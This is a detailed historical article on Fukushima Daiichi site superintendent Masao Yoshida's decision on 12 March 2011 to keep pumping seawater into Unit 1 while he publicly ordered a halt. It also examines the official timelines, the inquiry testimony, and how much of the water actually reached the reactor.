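# Masao Yoshida's refusal to stop seawater injection at Fukushima Daiichi

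## The events of 12 March 2011 according to the records and inquiries

Masao Yoshida ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant when the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 crippled it. By the evening of 12 March, fire engines were pumping seawater into the Unit 1 reactor to cool its fuel. A senior colleague telephoned from the Prime Minister's Office in Tokyo to say that the seawater injection had to wait for the Prime Minister's approval, and the headquarters of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), agreed to a halt. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to keep going, then announced to the room that it would stop. TEPCO headquarters did not find out until late May.

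As site superintendent, Yoshida headed the plant and its emergency response. Born in 1955, he studied nuclear engineering, joined TEPCO in 1979 and took over at Fukushima Daiichi in June 2010. He died of cancer in July 2013. Before running the plant, he had led the headquarters department that managed TEPCO's nuclear equipment. In 2008 that department received a calculation that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant, and took it to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. Muto chose to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the method first, and TEPCO built no new sea defences at the plant before the 2011 tsunami. In March 2025, according to the picture agency Imagelink Global, Japan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeal in the criminal case over the failure to prevent the disaster. This left Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, the colleague who made the telephone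 call, acquitted.

### Why the reactor needed seawater

Fukushima Daiichi was the first nuclear station that TEPCO built, and construction of Unit 1, its oldest reactor, began in 1967, according to the *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations (the Government Investigation Committee). The cabinet appointed this committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura.

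A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei, releasing more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, control rods, which absorb neutrons, slid into the three running reactors and ended the chain reaction. The fuel stayed hot because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat falls from 6 or 7 per cent of full power at shutdown to roughly half of one per cent a day later. Unit 1 produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so on the evening of 12 March its fuel was still giving off something like 7 megawatts. Heating a kilogram of cold water to boiling point and turning it to steam takes about 2.6 megajoules, so 7 megawatts boils away some 2.7 kilograms a second, or close to ten tonnes an hour. If nobody replaces that water, the level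 sinks below the top of the fuel, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and react with steam to make hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

Replacing the water that boils away in a reactor normally takes electricity. TEPCO reported in a summary of the accident that the earthquake cut the supply from the grid and that the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Then a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded them. Every motor-driven pump was now useless, according to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Unit 1 also lost its batteries, and with them its instruments and most of its controls. Its isolation condenser, an emergency cooler that needs no pumps, failed too, though Yoshida did not realise this until nearly midnight.

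That left the plant's fire-fighting pipes, which operators could connect to the reactor. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* (2011) traces the attempts. At about 17:12 on 11 March, Yoshida asked for ways to use the pipes and a fire engine. A diesel fire pump was running by 20:50, but it could not overcome the pressure inside the reactor, and it broke down at 01:48. At 05:46 on 12 March, a fire engine began injecting fresh water from the nearest fire tank. By early afternoon it had pumped about 80,000 litres, an average of nearly 9,000 litres an hour, but not all of it may have reached the fuel.

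The fire tanks held limited fresh water, but the Pacific was nearby and the tsunami had left seawater in a pit in front of Unit 3. Chloride in seawater corrodes steel, salt cakes onto the fuel as the water boils off, and the owner must expect never to run the reactor again. Critics accused TEPCO of holding back for that reason. TEPCO pointed to its own orders in reply, and their timing supports the company. Yoshida ordered preparations at noon, and TEPCO told the regulator at 15:18 that it would inject seawater, more than two hours before any minister ordered it. These times do not show whether anybody hesitated earlier that morning.

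The other worry that evening was recriticality, the restart of a chain reaction in fuel that had been shut down. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. If the control rods have melted away but the fuel beside them has roughly kept its spacing, adding water could in principle restart the reaction. The chlorine in seawater absorbs some neutrons, so seawater is, if anything, slightly less likely than fresh water to do this. Boron absorbs neutrons far more strongly, so operators dissolve boron compounds in the water when they fear recriticality. The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (2023), which works on the plant's clean-up, lists one of these, sodium pentaborate, as a "criticality prevention agent". A person worried about recriticality at Unit 1 thus had a reason to ask for boron, and the plant had boric acid in store. They had no reason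 to prefer fresh water to seawater on these grounds, and leaving the fuel dry would have been more dangerous than risking recriticality.

### Who could decide what

The site superintendent's authority came from the *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (1999), which requires a nuclear operator to put each site's manager in charge of that site's emergency organisation (Article 9). Once a serious event occurs, the manager must immediately have the organisation carry out the responses "necessary for preventing the occurrence or progression (expansion) of a nuclear disaster" (Article 25). This duty is broad, but the manager must fulfil it in line with the company's emergency plan.

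In Asahi Shimbun's May 2011 report *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, TEPCO explained that the plant head could deal with normal accidents alone but needed the president's confirmation and approval for something as grave as putting seawater into a reactor. The president, Masataka Shimizu, also headed the emergency response at headquarters. He was on a business trip in western Japan when the earthquake struck and did not reach the office until about 09:00 on 12 March. A managing director led the response in his absence.

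Banri Kaieda, the minister of economy, trade and industry, could give a reactor operator binding orders under Article 64 of the Reactor Regulation Act. Prime Minister Naoto Kan headed the nuclear emergency response headquarters, which the government had set up on the evening of 11 March. Article 20 of the emergency law allowed him to instruct the operator himself or have the minister issue an order. Kan therefore had the power to stop the seawater injection. According to the Government Investigation Committee, he did not use it, and the only formal order about seawater on the evening of 12 March was Kaieda's order to inject it.

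Takekuro, who telephoned Yoshida, had no place in this structure. He was a TEPCO "fellow", a senior figure with a nuclear background, who had become the company's liaison at the Prime Minister's Office more or less by accident. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the committee's final report, recounts that on the afternoon of 11 March Kan, dissatisfied with the regulator's answers, asked TEPCO to send people who could explain the situation. Takekuro came with three others, gave a general explanation and left, and the office called them back at about 19:00. TEPCO had planned to report to its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and had not expected to keep staff with the Prime Minister. The four had no special line to the plant and relied on their mobile phones, which did not work in the crisis centre in the basement.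 The people around Kan learned of the explosion at Unit 1 from television. Fax machines and computers from TEPCO arrived on the morning of 13 March.

Advice from the Prime Minister's Office nonetheless reached TEPCO headquarters and Yoshida through this improvised line. The Government Investigation Committee found that Yoshida had usually already decided to do what the Office suggested, so the advice changed little. On several occasions it conflicted with his decisions, and headquarters and Yoshida followed the advice. The committee listed the seawater injection at Unit 1 among these conflicts, although in that case the advice changed only what headquarters decided and what Yoshida announced.

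### The day by the clock

TEPCO published a short timeline on 26 May 2011, *The Time-line Regarding Seawater Injection to Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi*, and later a fuller one, *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. The Government Investigation Committee covered the same hours in more detail in its interim report's chapter on the response at the plant, *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所における事故対処*. The main times are the same in all three accounts.

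At about 12:00 Yoshida ordered preparations for seawater injection, and Shimizu confirmed and approved them. (*福島第一原子力発電所１号機海水注入の時系列と中断* (2011) states that fresh water was being injected at this point; TEPCO's English version mistranslates this as seawater.) Shimizu approved the injection itself at about 14:50. The fresh water ran out about three minutes later, and at 14:54 Yoshida ordered the switch to seawater. In Tokyo, Kaieda was growing impatient, and at 15:04 he remarked that he would issue an order if the plant went on without injecting seawater. At 15:18 TEPCO faxed NISA and the Cabinet Secretariat that injection would start as soon as the line was ready.

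The seawater injection line was almost ready when a hydrogen explosion blew apart the Unit 1 reactor building at 15:36. The blast injured workers, scattered radioactive debris and tore the hoses. Crews who went back after 17:20 found that the three fire engines lined up to relay the seawater had broken windows, but their pumps still worked. The crews cleared rubble in fading light and high radiation, collected fresh hose from the plant's hydrants and laid it by hand over several hundred metres, from the pit in front of Unit 3 to the inlet at Unit 1.

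At 17:55 Kaieda orally gave the formal order to fill the reactor with seawater, and by 18:05 TEPCO headquarters and the plant had both learned of it over their video link. His officials did not draw up the written order until 20:05, but writing up an oral order afterwards was fairly common. Meanwhile, in the Prime Minister's office on the fifth floor, Kan was discussing seawater with Kaieda, Takekuro and Haruki Madarame, chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's expert advisory body. The committee called its account of this meeting provisional because it had not yet interviewed Kan. In that account, Madarame and Takekuro both urged injecting water quickly, including seawater. Kan asked whether seawater might cause recriticality, and Madarame's reply that the possibility needed little consideration did not satisfy him. When someone asked how soon they had to decide, Takekuro,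 who knew about the torn hoses, said the work would take an hour or two, so they agreed to meet again at about 19:30.

The crews began injecting seawater at about 19:04, sooner than expected. The reactor had received no water from the fire engines for more than four hours. TEPCO told NISA at about 19:06, and NISA told its staff in the basement of the Prime Minister's Office, but the news never reached the fifth floor.

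Before the meeting resumed, Takekuro had to find out whether the plant had pumps for the seawater, whether the pipes were intact, and whether operators could still control the reactor afterwards. He telephoned Yoshida, who told him that seawater was already going in. Takekuro then pressed him to hold off, since the Prime Minister's Office was still considering the matter, and decided to treat the water already pumped as a test of the line. TEPCO said his message came at about 19:25 and went to headquarters as well as to the plant. These times must be approximate, because headquarters was already telling NISA at about 19:27 that injection had started and then stopped to await the Prime Minister's instruction, which leaves very little time for a call, a consultation and a report.

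The consultation took place over the video conference. Officials at headquarters, and Muto at the government's emergency centre near the plant, thought TEPCO could hardly go on without Kan's consent and would have to stop temporarily. According to TEPCO, Takekuro expected to negotiate approval quickly and keep the delay short. Yoshida had no date for a restart and thought the reactor could only get worse without water. He called over the man in charge of the injection and told him, too quietly for the microphones or the people nearby to pick up, that he was about to order a stop but that the man must not stop the water under any circumstances. Then he gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear. Everyone at headquarters believed the order was real, as did almost everyone at the plant apart from Yoshida and the few people running the pumps.

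When the fifth-floor meeting resumed, Kan agreed to the seawater injection at once. Takekuro now had no reason to mention the supposed test, and he telephoned headquarters with the approval. At about 20:20 Yoshida ordered a "restart" of the injection, although the pumps had never stopped, and the plant reported the restart to headquarters and NISA. At 20:45 the plant decided to mix boric acid into the seawater in the pit to guard against recriticality.

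### A pause of 55 minutes

The records of that evening contain two false entries. The first is the stop in injection that headquarters reported at 19:27. The second is the start time, which TEPCO recorded as 20:20 because it had classed everything before Kan's approval as a test. TEPCO faxed that time to NISA, and the government presented it as fact for the next two months.

On 16 May TEPCO released a document with a different sequence, in which the injection started at 19:04, stopped at 19:25 and restarted at 20:20. The Japan Times (2011) then carried a Kyodo news agency report in which unnamed government sources said that TEPCO had suspended the injection for 55 minutes at Kan's direction. Critics were already asking whether delay over the seawater had caused the meltdown, and the report now linked Kan to the delay. On 21 May the government and TEPCO stated jointly that TEPCO had decided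 on its own to stop and had resumed at Kan's instruction. Two days later Sadakazu Tanigaki, leader of the opposition Liberal Democratic Party, attacked Kan over the affair in a lower house committee.

According to the committee's findings, Kan could not have ordered TEPCO to interrupt the injection, as he was accused of doing, because nobody had told him it had begun. His doubts about recriticality may well have prompted Takekuro's call, but that is a weaker accusation.

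Both sides were arguing about a halt in the injection that had not happened. According to Asahi Shimbun, TEPCO had compiled its May chronology from memos and what headquarters staff remembered, without checking it with the people at the plant. The company checked with them on 24 and 25 May, after the row in parliament and while investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency were in Japan, and Yoshida then said that he had kept the pumps running. On 26 May TEPCO announced that the injection had continued by decision of the site superintendent. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (2011) was among the newspaper reports of this reversal the next day.

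Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, told reporters the same afternoon that he, Kan and Kaieda had first learned of a start and a pause from a memo in late April or early May (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2011). The memo was based on a report from TEPCO to NISA, and he had seen no reason to doubt it. Edano was defending his own government, but on this point his account fits the committee's finding that neither message reached the fifth floor that night. One reporter said TEPCO was now tracing the mistake to an answer from Yoshida, which seems to conflict with the company's admission that it had never asked the plant. Both can be true if the answer was the "restart" that Yoshida reported on 12 March. Edano blamed poor checking and saw no intent to deceive among the TEPCO staff who gathered and published the information.

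### What the records can show

For its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), TEPCO checked operating journals, whiteboards, alarm records and instrument charts, and interviewed about 600 people. Its table of operations at the plant, *各種操作実績取り纏め*, draws on shift logs and on exchanges between the plant and headquarters. The Government Investigation Committee also had notebooks in which staff had recorded telephone reports, and notes of the video conference written at Fukushima Daiichi and at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, where staff were listening in.

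Records made at the time are strong on approvals, faxes and the explosion, because several people in different places wrote down the same thing. They are weak on whether the seawater injection stopped, the question that made the evening famous. An honest note-taker at 19:25 would have written that it had, because Yoshida said so aloud. Neither TEPCO's correction nor the committee's narrative cites a flow reading or a pump log for the 55 minutes when injection was supposedly suspended. Both rely on what Yoshida and the people around him said afterwards.

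TEPCO recorded the video conference, and in August 2012 it let journalists view about 150 hours of the footage, only about a third of which has sound. The sound begins shortly before 23:00 on 12 March, some three and a half hours after Takekuro's call, so the discussion of the halt survives at best as silent footage. A complete soundtrack would have preserved the views of headquarters and Yoshida's loud order to stop. He had lowered his voice for the order to continue the injection so that the microphones would miss it.

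## What Yoshida and the others testified

There is no sound from the video conference, so the evidence of what Takekuro told Yoshida, and what Yoshida told the man in charge of the pumps, comes from the people involved. Yoshida left by far the longest account. The Government Investigation Committee interviewed him 13 times between July and November 2011, and the transcripts became known as the Yoshida testimony.

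### Thirteen interviews

According to the Asahi Shimbun's *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident as Told by Plant Manager Masao Yoshida* (2014), eleven sessions took place at J-Village, a football training centre 20 kilometres south of the plant, and two in the earthquake-proof building from which Yoshida had run the emergency response. They fill over 400 pages and lasted more than 28 hours in total, whereas the committee's 772 interviewees averaged slightly less than two hours each. Prosecutors on loan to the committee led the questioning, although one investigator began by telling Yoshida that they wanted to build up knowledge for posterity, not to establish responsibility.

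The committee interviewed witnesses in private. According to a news report reposted by TokyoProgressive, it promised to disclose testimony only "to the extent necessary" and to withhold anything the witnesses did not want released. But at the first session an investigator warned Yoshida that the committee might publish his words almost verbatim, and he replied, "That is OK." He later asked in writing that the transcripts not be published.

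The government made this letter public in May 2014, three days after the Asahi began a series based on a leaked copy of the testimony. The Prime Minister's Office explained at the time that Yoshida had allowed the committee to show his interviews to the Diet commission, parliament's separate inquiry. The Japan Times (2014) reported that he objected to wider publication partly because he might have got some facts wrong. He also feared that readers would take his interviews for the whole truth without comparing them with other documents and witnesses.

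The government released the transcripts of Yoshida's interviews on 11 September 2014, 14 months after he died, together with interviews of 18 other people. Yoshihide Suga, then the chief cabinet secretary, told reporters that newspaper excerpts had already caused the misunderstanding Yoshida feared, and that readers could now compare his words with those of others. According to the Prime Minister's Office record of that press conference, the 18 others were 11 politicians, five officials and two scholars. None of them worked for TEPCO, so the release did not include an interview with Takekuro, the other person on the telephone call, to compare with Yoshida's account.

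The government also blacked out passages, citing personal information, the interests of third parties and national security. Edano complained that officials had deleted more than ten times as many sections of his interview as he had requested. Suga denied this and said Edano had agreed to the deletions, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

### Two orders in one room

The plant's emergency room was on the second floor of the earthquake-proof building. Yoshida sat at a main table with his deputies and the heads of the teams for operations, repairs, engineering and safety, according to the Government Investigation Committee. Each team's staff worked in booths behind the table. When a team learned something that everyone needed to know, its head read it into a microphone, and a video link connected the table to TEPCO headquarters in Tokyo. With one loud sentence, Yoshida could therefore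 convince staff at both the plant and headquarters that the pumps were stopping.

Yoshida had decided to use seawater hours before Takekuro called. According to Sputnik International (2014), he said that "there had been no such case anywhere in the world", but that only the sea could supply unlimited water. Neither Takekuro nor headquarters gave him a technical reason to think seawater would harm the reactor. He was therefore weighing the lack of approval against the danger of leaving the fuel without water, with no date for restarting the injection.

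Before publicly ordering the halt, Yoshida quietly told the man in charge to keep the water running. The Japan Times reported this sequence in late November 2011, citing government and TEPCO sources, as Yoshida was about to leave his post for medical treatment. The sequence shows that he did not announce the halt and then change his mind. His advance warning made sure that the order would have no effect, whereas if he had announced the halt first, the crew might have shut off the water before he could reach them.

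This part of the testimony is more believable because Yoshida was admitting to prosecutors that he had deceived his superiors and most of the people in the room. To improve his reputation, he could have claimed that he refused openly, although dozens of people had heard him order the stop and would have contradicted him.

### What Kan asked and what Takekuro passed on

None of the principal accounts contains an order from Prime Minister Kan to halt the injection, though in the popular version of the story he gave one and Yoshida defied it. Yoshida was not in the fifth-floor meeting and learned of Kan's wishes about the seawater only through Takekuro.

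Takekuro's side is known mainly from what TEPCO and the committee wrote about him. In its timeline, TEPCO describes his message as his own judgement that the Prime Minister had not yet consented. In a passage on the chain of command in its 2012 report, TEPCO uses a verb meaning "advised" or "urged" for what Takekuro did, and says that headquarters decided to stop. The company had an interest in softening the language. The Japan Times, by contrast, wrote of an "order" from a senior executive at headquarters, which conflates Takekuro's call from the Prime Minister's Office with headquarters' later decision.

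Takekuro was also in an uncomfortable position. The Government Investigation Committee found that he and his colleagues felt the politicians expected them to obtain and understand information about the plant. When Yoshida said that the water was already flowing, Takekuro could have gone back to Kan and corrected his estimate of an hour or two. Instead he asked Yoshida to wait for the politicians. The accounts of his call do not establish why. He may have wanted to avoid an awkward explanation, or he may have believed that starting without the Prime Minister would make later decisions harder to get approved.

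Kan told the committee that he never instructed TEPCO to halt the injection, and he blamed miscommunication and misunderstanding within the company. After months of accusations he had a strong motive to deny it, but his denial fits the committee's finding that nobody had told him the injection had started. It also fits TEPCO's account, even though blaming Kan would have suited the company. In May 2011 TEPCO may have avoided accusing the Prime Minister because it needed the government's help to pay compensation, but that explains less well why it still attributed the decision to its own headquarters in June 2012, when Kan had been out of office for nine months.

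The accounts differ more over what Madarame advised. According to the joint statement that the government and TEPCO issued on 21 May 2011, he warned of a "danger" of recriticality. Madarame protested, and the next day he went to the Prime Minister's Office to discuss the facts with officials. Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Tetsuro Fukuyama, who attended, confirmed the meeting to reporters on 23 May, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The government then changed the wording to say that Madarame had told them only that the possibility was "not zero". In the committee's later narrative, he all but dismissed the possibility.

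These versions give Kan different reasons to hesitate. A warning of danger from the country's senior safety adviser would have justified a delay while somebody found boric acid. "Not zero" is harder to interpret, because an engineer can use it to mean a negligible risk and a worried politician can easily hear it as a warning. If Madarame dismissed the risk outright, the doubt was Kan's own. Madarame was defending his professional reputation and Kan his political one, so neither man's memory should settle the matter alone. But even in the version least favourable to Kan, he asked for advice about recriticality and did not order anyone to stop the pumping.

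The accounts suggest that Takekuro took Kan's unfinished discussion to mean that the plant had no permission, and that headquarters treated the lack of permission as a reason to stop. Takekuro probably would not have asked for a delay without Kan's question, but each man at TEPCO who passed the message on made it firmer than what Kan had said.

### Pressure from Tokyo

In the morning, before the call in which Tokyo pressed Yoshida to wait on seawater, headquarters and the government had repeatedly urged him to speed up venting, the release of radioactive steam to lower the pressure inside the damaged plant. Yoshida told the investigators that headquarters had a distinctly different picture of events from the people at the plant, and that the gap was even wider between the plant and the Prime Minister's Office.

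By about 02:00 on 12 March, Kan had concluded that his office would have to make decisions without properly understanding conditions at the plant, so he arranged to visit. He considered himself better versed in nuclear technology than the ministers and aides he might have sent. Edano warned him that the trip could bring political criticism, but Kan went and met Yoshida at about 07:11. The two men spoke directly, but the visit did not establish a reliable channel between them for the decisions that followed.

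Yoshida had patchy information. Chihiro Kamisawa of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, notes in slides on the testimony (2014) that the Unit 1 control room was less than 400 metres from Yoshida's building. But with the communications equipment dead, a single exchange of reactor readings could take an hour. Yoshida was better placed than anyone in Tokyo to judge what his crews could do, but he did not necessarily know what was happening inside the reactor.

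Yoshida also felt the plant had been left to cope on its own. He admitted that he had no ready way to cool the reactors once the emergency power was gone. According to a reporter at a press conference recorded by the Prime Minister's Office, he thanked the Self-Defense Forces, the police and the fire services, but complained that some of those who came were not much use. In the transcripts he calls TEPCO's president "that gentleman" and Kan or Madarame "that guy".

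Some of this anger may have built up afterwards. By the time of the interviews, Yoshida had lived through three explosions, months of emergency work and a public row about his conduct. His complaints are good evidence that he distrusted the people above him by the summer of 2011, but somewhat weaker evidence of what he thought when Takekuro rang. His descriptions of those people should also be treated with caution, because he had ignored his superiors and so had an interest in showing that they did not understand the situation.

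### Two newspapers and one order

The fiercest argument over the testimony was about a different order, which Yoshida gave three days after the seawater call. On the night of 14 March, pressure and temperature were rising fast in Unit 2. The Japan Times describes an exhausted Yoshida muttering to workers from other companies, "Everyone, please just go home." The next morning, about 650 of the roughly 720 people at the plant left for Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO nuclear plant about 10 kilometres away.

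In May 2014, the Asahi reported from its leaked copy that these 650 people had disobeyed Yoshida and fled. The Sankei, its conservative rival, then obtained the text and concluded from the same passage that Yoshida's instructions had not reached the workers properly, and that he later agreed that going to Daini had been the right decision. The Irish Times' *‘Fukushima-Gate’ tapes deepen dispute over nuclear legacy* described the quarrel as part of a wider dispute over nuclear power. The Asahi opposed restarting Japan's idle reactors, and the Sankei accused it of twisting Yoshida's words to help the anti-nuclear cause.

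The Asahi retracted its story on 11 September, the day the government released the transcripts, and its president apologised. The newspaper had evidence that Yoshida wanted people to wait nearby and that most of them went to Daini. To call this disobedience, it also needed evidence that the workers knew what he wanted and ignored it.

Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for people seeking prosecutions over the accident, thought the Asahi had given in too easily when it retracted its story. In a paper of September 2014 he argued that the move to Daini went against Yoshida's instruction that necessary staff should wait nearby. The Asahi's own press committee upheld the retraction in November. Kaido answered in a second paper that a TEPCO press release and notes taken at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa clearly recorded an instruction to wait within the plant's grounds, and that TEPCO had hidden the move to Daini at its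 press conference that morning. He makes a serious case that the evacuation departed from Yoshida's order, but his documents do not show that 650 people knowingly defied him, the claim that had made the story sensational.

A related dispute was over whether TEPCO had meant to abandon the plant altogether. Kan and his ministers believed it had, after hearing from its executives. One official, in testimony that TEPCO reproduced, reasoned that the company's president would not have telephoned him personally unless a grave decision had been made. TEPCO and Yoshida both denied any such plan. Yoshida said he had thought of sending away everyone except a small crew to look after the reactors. As with the seawater, people in the Prime Minister's Office and at TEPCO understood the same telephone calls differently.

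### How far to trust the transcripts

The lawyer Yoshinori Ito, a former investigator for the Diet commission, gave a talk in October 2014 called *How to Read the Yoshida Testimony*. He valued the transcripts because they record the questions and answers nearly word for word. But he considered Yoshida's testimony worthless as evidence of the reactors' condition, because Yoshida spent the crisis in the emergency room and relied on telephones and messengers for news.

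Yoshida could testify directly about the telephone call, the video conference and both orders, because he took part in the first two and gave the orders himself. He was not beside the fire engines, and he could not see whether the water was reaching the fuel.

The transcripts also contain some evidence that Yoshida was a frank witness. The investigators pressed him on whether the earthquake had broken any pipes before the tsunami arrived, and one suggested that 50 minutes would have been enough to find out. Agreeing would have helped TEPCO, which blamed the tsunami for the disaster, but Yoshida said that he did not know and could not rule out damage. In another exchange, quoted by Kamisawa, he explained that the ventilation system that might have cleared hydrogen from the reactor building had no power. He said that he and his colleagues had known this but had somehow kept assuming that air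 was moving through the building. He also admitted missing a warning at Unit 1.

Time and hindsight are harder to allow for. Ito noticed a difference in tone between the August and November interviews. The Cabinet Office's *聴取結果書; 事故時の状況とその対応について(2)* (2011), the 37-page record of the 6 November session, has an archive index that lists the isolation condenser and reactor cooling among its subjects. By then, Yoshida had had eight months to learn what had gone wrong with both. The Asahi's reporters thought he tried to separate what he had believed during the accident from what he learned later. Even a careful witness can fail at this without noticing, and Yoshida acknowledged in his letter that he might have made mistakes.

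No one questioned Yoshida on behalf of the people he criticised. The prosecutors were persistent, but they did not bring in Takekuro to dispute his version of the call, as a lawyer might have done at a trial. Yoshida had also committed himself in May, when TEPCO announced that he had kept the pumps running, some two months before his first interview. If he had misremembered Takekuro's words by then, repeating the story to the committee would not have corrected the mistake. The committee's account of the quiet order has firmer support, because the man in charge of the injection had to hear the order and act on it.

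## How much difference the seawater made

If Yoshida's account of the two orders is right, the fire engines kept pumping seawater through the 55 minutes when TEPCO headquarters believed they had stopped. Whether this helped depends on the state of the fuel by then and how much of the seawater reached it. The continued pumping cannot have affected the explosion at Unit 1, which happened at 15:36, three and a half hours before seawater injection began.

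### The core by the evening of 12 March

TEPCO has simulated the accident with MAAP, a computer program for modeling severe reactor accidents. In the results given in TEPCO's *Examination into water injection by fire engines*, the water level fell to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 on 11 March and to the bottom at about 19:40. Seawater injection began at 19:04 the next evening, more than 23 hours after the fuel was fully uncovered.

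Steam reacts with the fuel's zirconium tubes to produce hydrogen and heat, and for a while this heat can far exceed the decay heat. Shinya Mizokami of TEPCO, in slides for Japan's Atomic Energy Commission in April 2024, concluded that this reaction had damaged and melted the Unit 1 core before the end of 11 March, and that water from the fire engines contributed nothing to it. At Unit 2, he thinks, the fire engines put water onto fuel that was already dry and very hot, and the resulting reaction melted the core. Water added late can therefore do harm, though at Unit 1 it came too late to do this kind of damage.

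The times come from a model because the instruments were misleading. Unit 1's water-level gauges depended on water standing in thin tubes, and some of it had evaporated. From 00:30 to about 06:30 on 12 March, the gauges showed a constant level, which TEPCO takes to mean that the real level had dropped below the lowest point they could detect.

The model also assumes that the isolation condenser did nothing after the power failed. In a dissenting reconstruction from July 2016, Ritsuo Yoshioka argued that it kept working at about 40 per cent of capacity until the fuel began to emerge from the water at 17:50. He dated the start of melting to about 21:50 that night, still 21 hours before the seawater injection began. An early analysis by Shigenao Maruyama of Tohoku University, in May 2011, also found that the timing of the seawater made no essential difference. His finding adds little support,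 though, because he believed there had been no large meltdown, and later evidence has shown that there was.

The reactor vessel had probably also ruptured by the time any fire engine pumped water. TEPCO inferred this from its simulation, and it fits Mizokami's summary of where the fuel is now, according to which hardly any remains in the core or at the bottom of the vessel and most lies in the containment, the larger steel structure around the vessel. So on the evening of 12 March, no intact core was left to save. Water could still cool the molten fuel and slow its erosion of the concrete underneath, if enough reached it.

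### Where the water went

In late March 2011 TEPCO found a large volume of water in Unit 2's condenser, which turns used steam from the turbine back into water. The discovery led TEPCO to examine where the fire engines' water had gone. According to The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013), the engines had supplied several times what the three cores needed, but part of the water had flowed into pipes that did not lead to the reactors.

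At Unit 1 a fire engine pumped water into an inlet on the outside of the turbine building. The water ran through the fire-fighting pipes into the make-up water system, then through a spray line into the reactor. The make-up water system normally supplies clean water to equipment all over the plant, for washing machinery, filling tanks and sealing pump shafts. Seawater could escape through any open branch of that system, and engineers call this lost water bypass flow.

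TEPCO identified ten possible leak paths at Unit 1, in pipes from three-eighths of an inch to eight inches wide. Some had valves that open when they lose compressed air, and another had a valve designed to open when the power fails, so the blackout that made the fire engines necessary also opened some of the leaks. The radiation was too high for workers to go in and close the valves.

TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1 by fire engines* estimates the losses by treating the pipes as one junction with several exits. The flow Q through each exit is

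Q = √((P′ − P − ΔH) / C)

where P′ is the pressure at the junction, P the pressure at the far end, ΔH the pressure needed to lift the water to that height, and C the resistance of the pipe. The flows through all the exits must add up to what the fire engine pumps. On the evening of 12 March, the pressure at the reactor end was about 0.5 megapascals, roughly five times atmospheric pressure, while the condenser and the storage tank were at atmospheric pressure. It was easier for water to run into them than into the reactor. Of 32.4 cubic metres an hour leaving the fire engine, TEPCO calculated that 16.5 went to the condenser, 5.2 to the storage tank and 10.8 to the reactor.

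A third of the water would have been useful, but TEPCO suspected that the figure was too high. The calculation assumes that the fire engines always pumped at 1 megapascal, but staff reported only 0.46 megapascals at about 04:00 on 13 March, which would have left little or no pressure to push water into the reactor. For most periods, the calculated flow into the reactor was also larger than the recorded output of the fire engines, so at least one of the two must be wrong. TEPCO had estimated in a May 2014 handout that about 20 to 50 per cent of the water reached the reactor, and perhaps almost none at certain times. TEPCO's December 2017 edition of the estimate kept both the 10.8 figure and the warning.

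TEPCO also looked for signs of the water in the plant's readings. Water that lands on very hot fuel makes steam, which should raise the pressure in the containment. On 12 March the pressure rose after pumping stopped at 14:53 and again after it stopped at 21:45, but there were too many other possible causes for TEPCO to attribute the rises to the stops. On 14 March the pressure was falling gradually when the pumps stopped, and it kept falling as before. TEPCO concluded that the amount of water reaching the reactor was unknown and that the data showed no clear link between the plant's behaviour and pumping or breaks in pumping. It later added that the flow into the reactor might have dropped to zero before the pumps stopped on 14 March.

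Mizokami went further in 2024, writing on a slide that hardly any fire-engine water entered the Unit 1 reactor until 23 March, when the plant changed the route. The slide does not include the calculation behind this, but records from the time support it. According to a status sheet for 23 March 2011, the plant began using the feedwater line, one of the reactor's normal supply pipes, alongside the fire-fighting pipes at 02:33, and the flow rose from 2 to 18 cubic metres an hour. Two cubic metres an hour was too little, since TEPCO's design figures for the later cooling system show that the fuel still needed 2.6 on 12 April, after nearly three more weeks of radioactive decay. The status sheet also lists temperatures above 300°C at the top and bottom of the reactor vessel on the evening of 23 March, about twice the boiling point of water at the pressure inside.

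These figures are very hard to reconcile with TEPCO's calculation for the days after 14 March, which puts the flow into the reactor at almost 19 cubic metres an hour. The low figure is more believable, because TEPCO had already explained why its calculation was likely to overestimate the flow. If the low figure is right, most of the seawater Yoshida's crews pumped on the evening of 12 March ended up in the turbine building and a storage tank. TEPCO has since fitted a valve at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that lets operators shut off the branches to the turbine building.

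### Fifty-five minutes compared with the real pauses

Seawater injection did not stop at 19:25, but it was interrupted later. At 21:45 the same evening, less than an hour and a half after Yoshida's "restart", it stopped for just over two hours. At 01:10 on 14 March, the pit supplying Units 1 and 3 ran low and pumping to both stopped. Crews moved the hose intake and had water flowing to Unit 3 again by 03:20, but pumping to Unit 1 did not resume until 20:00.

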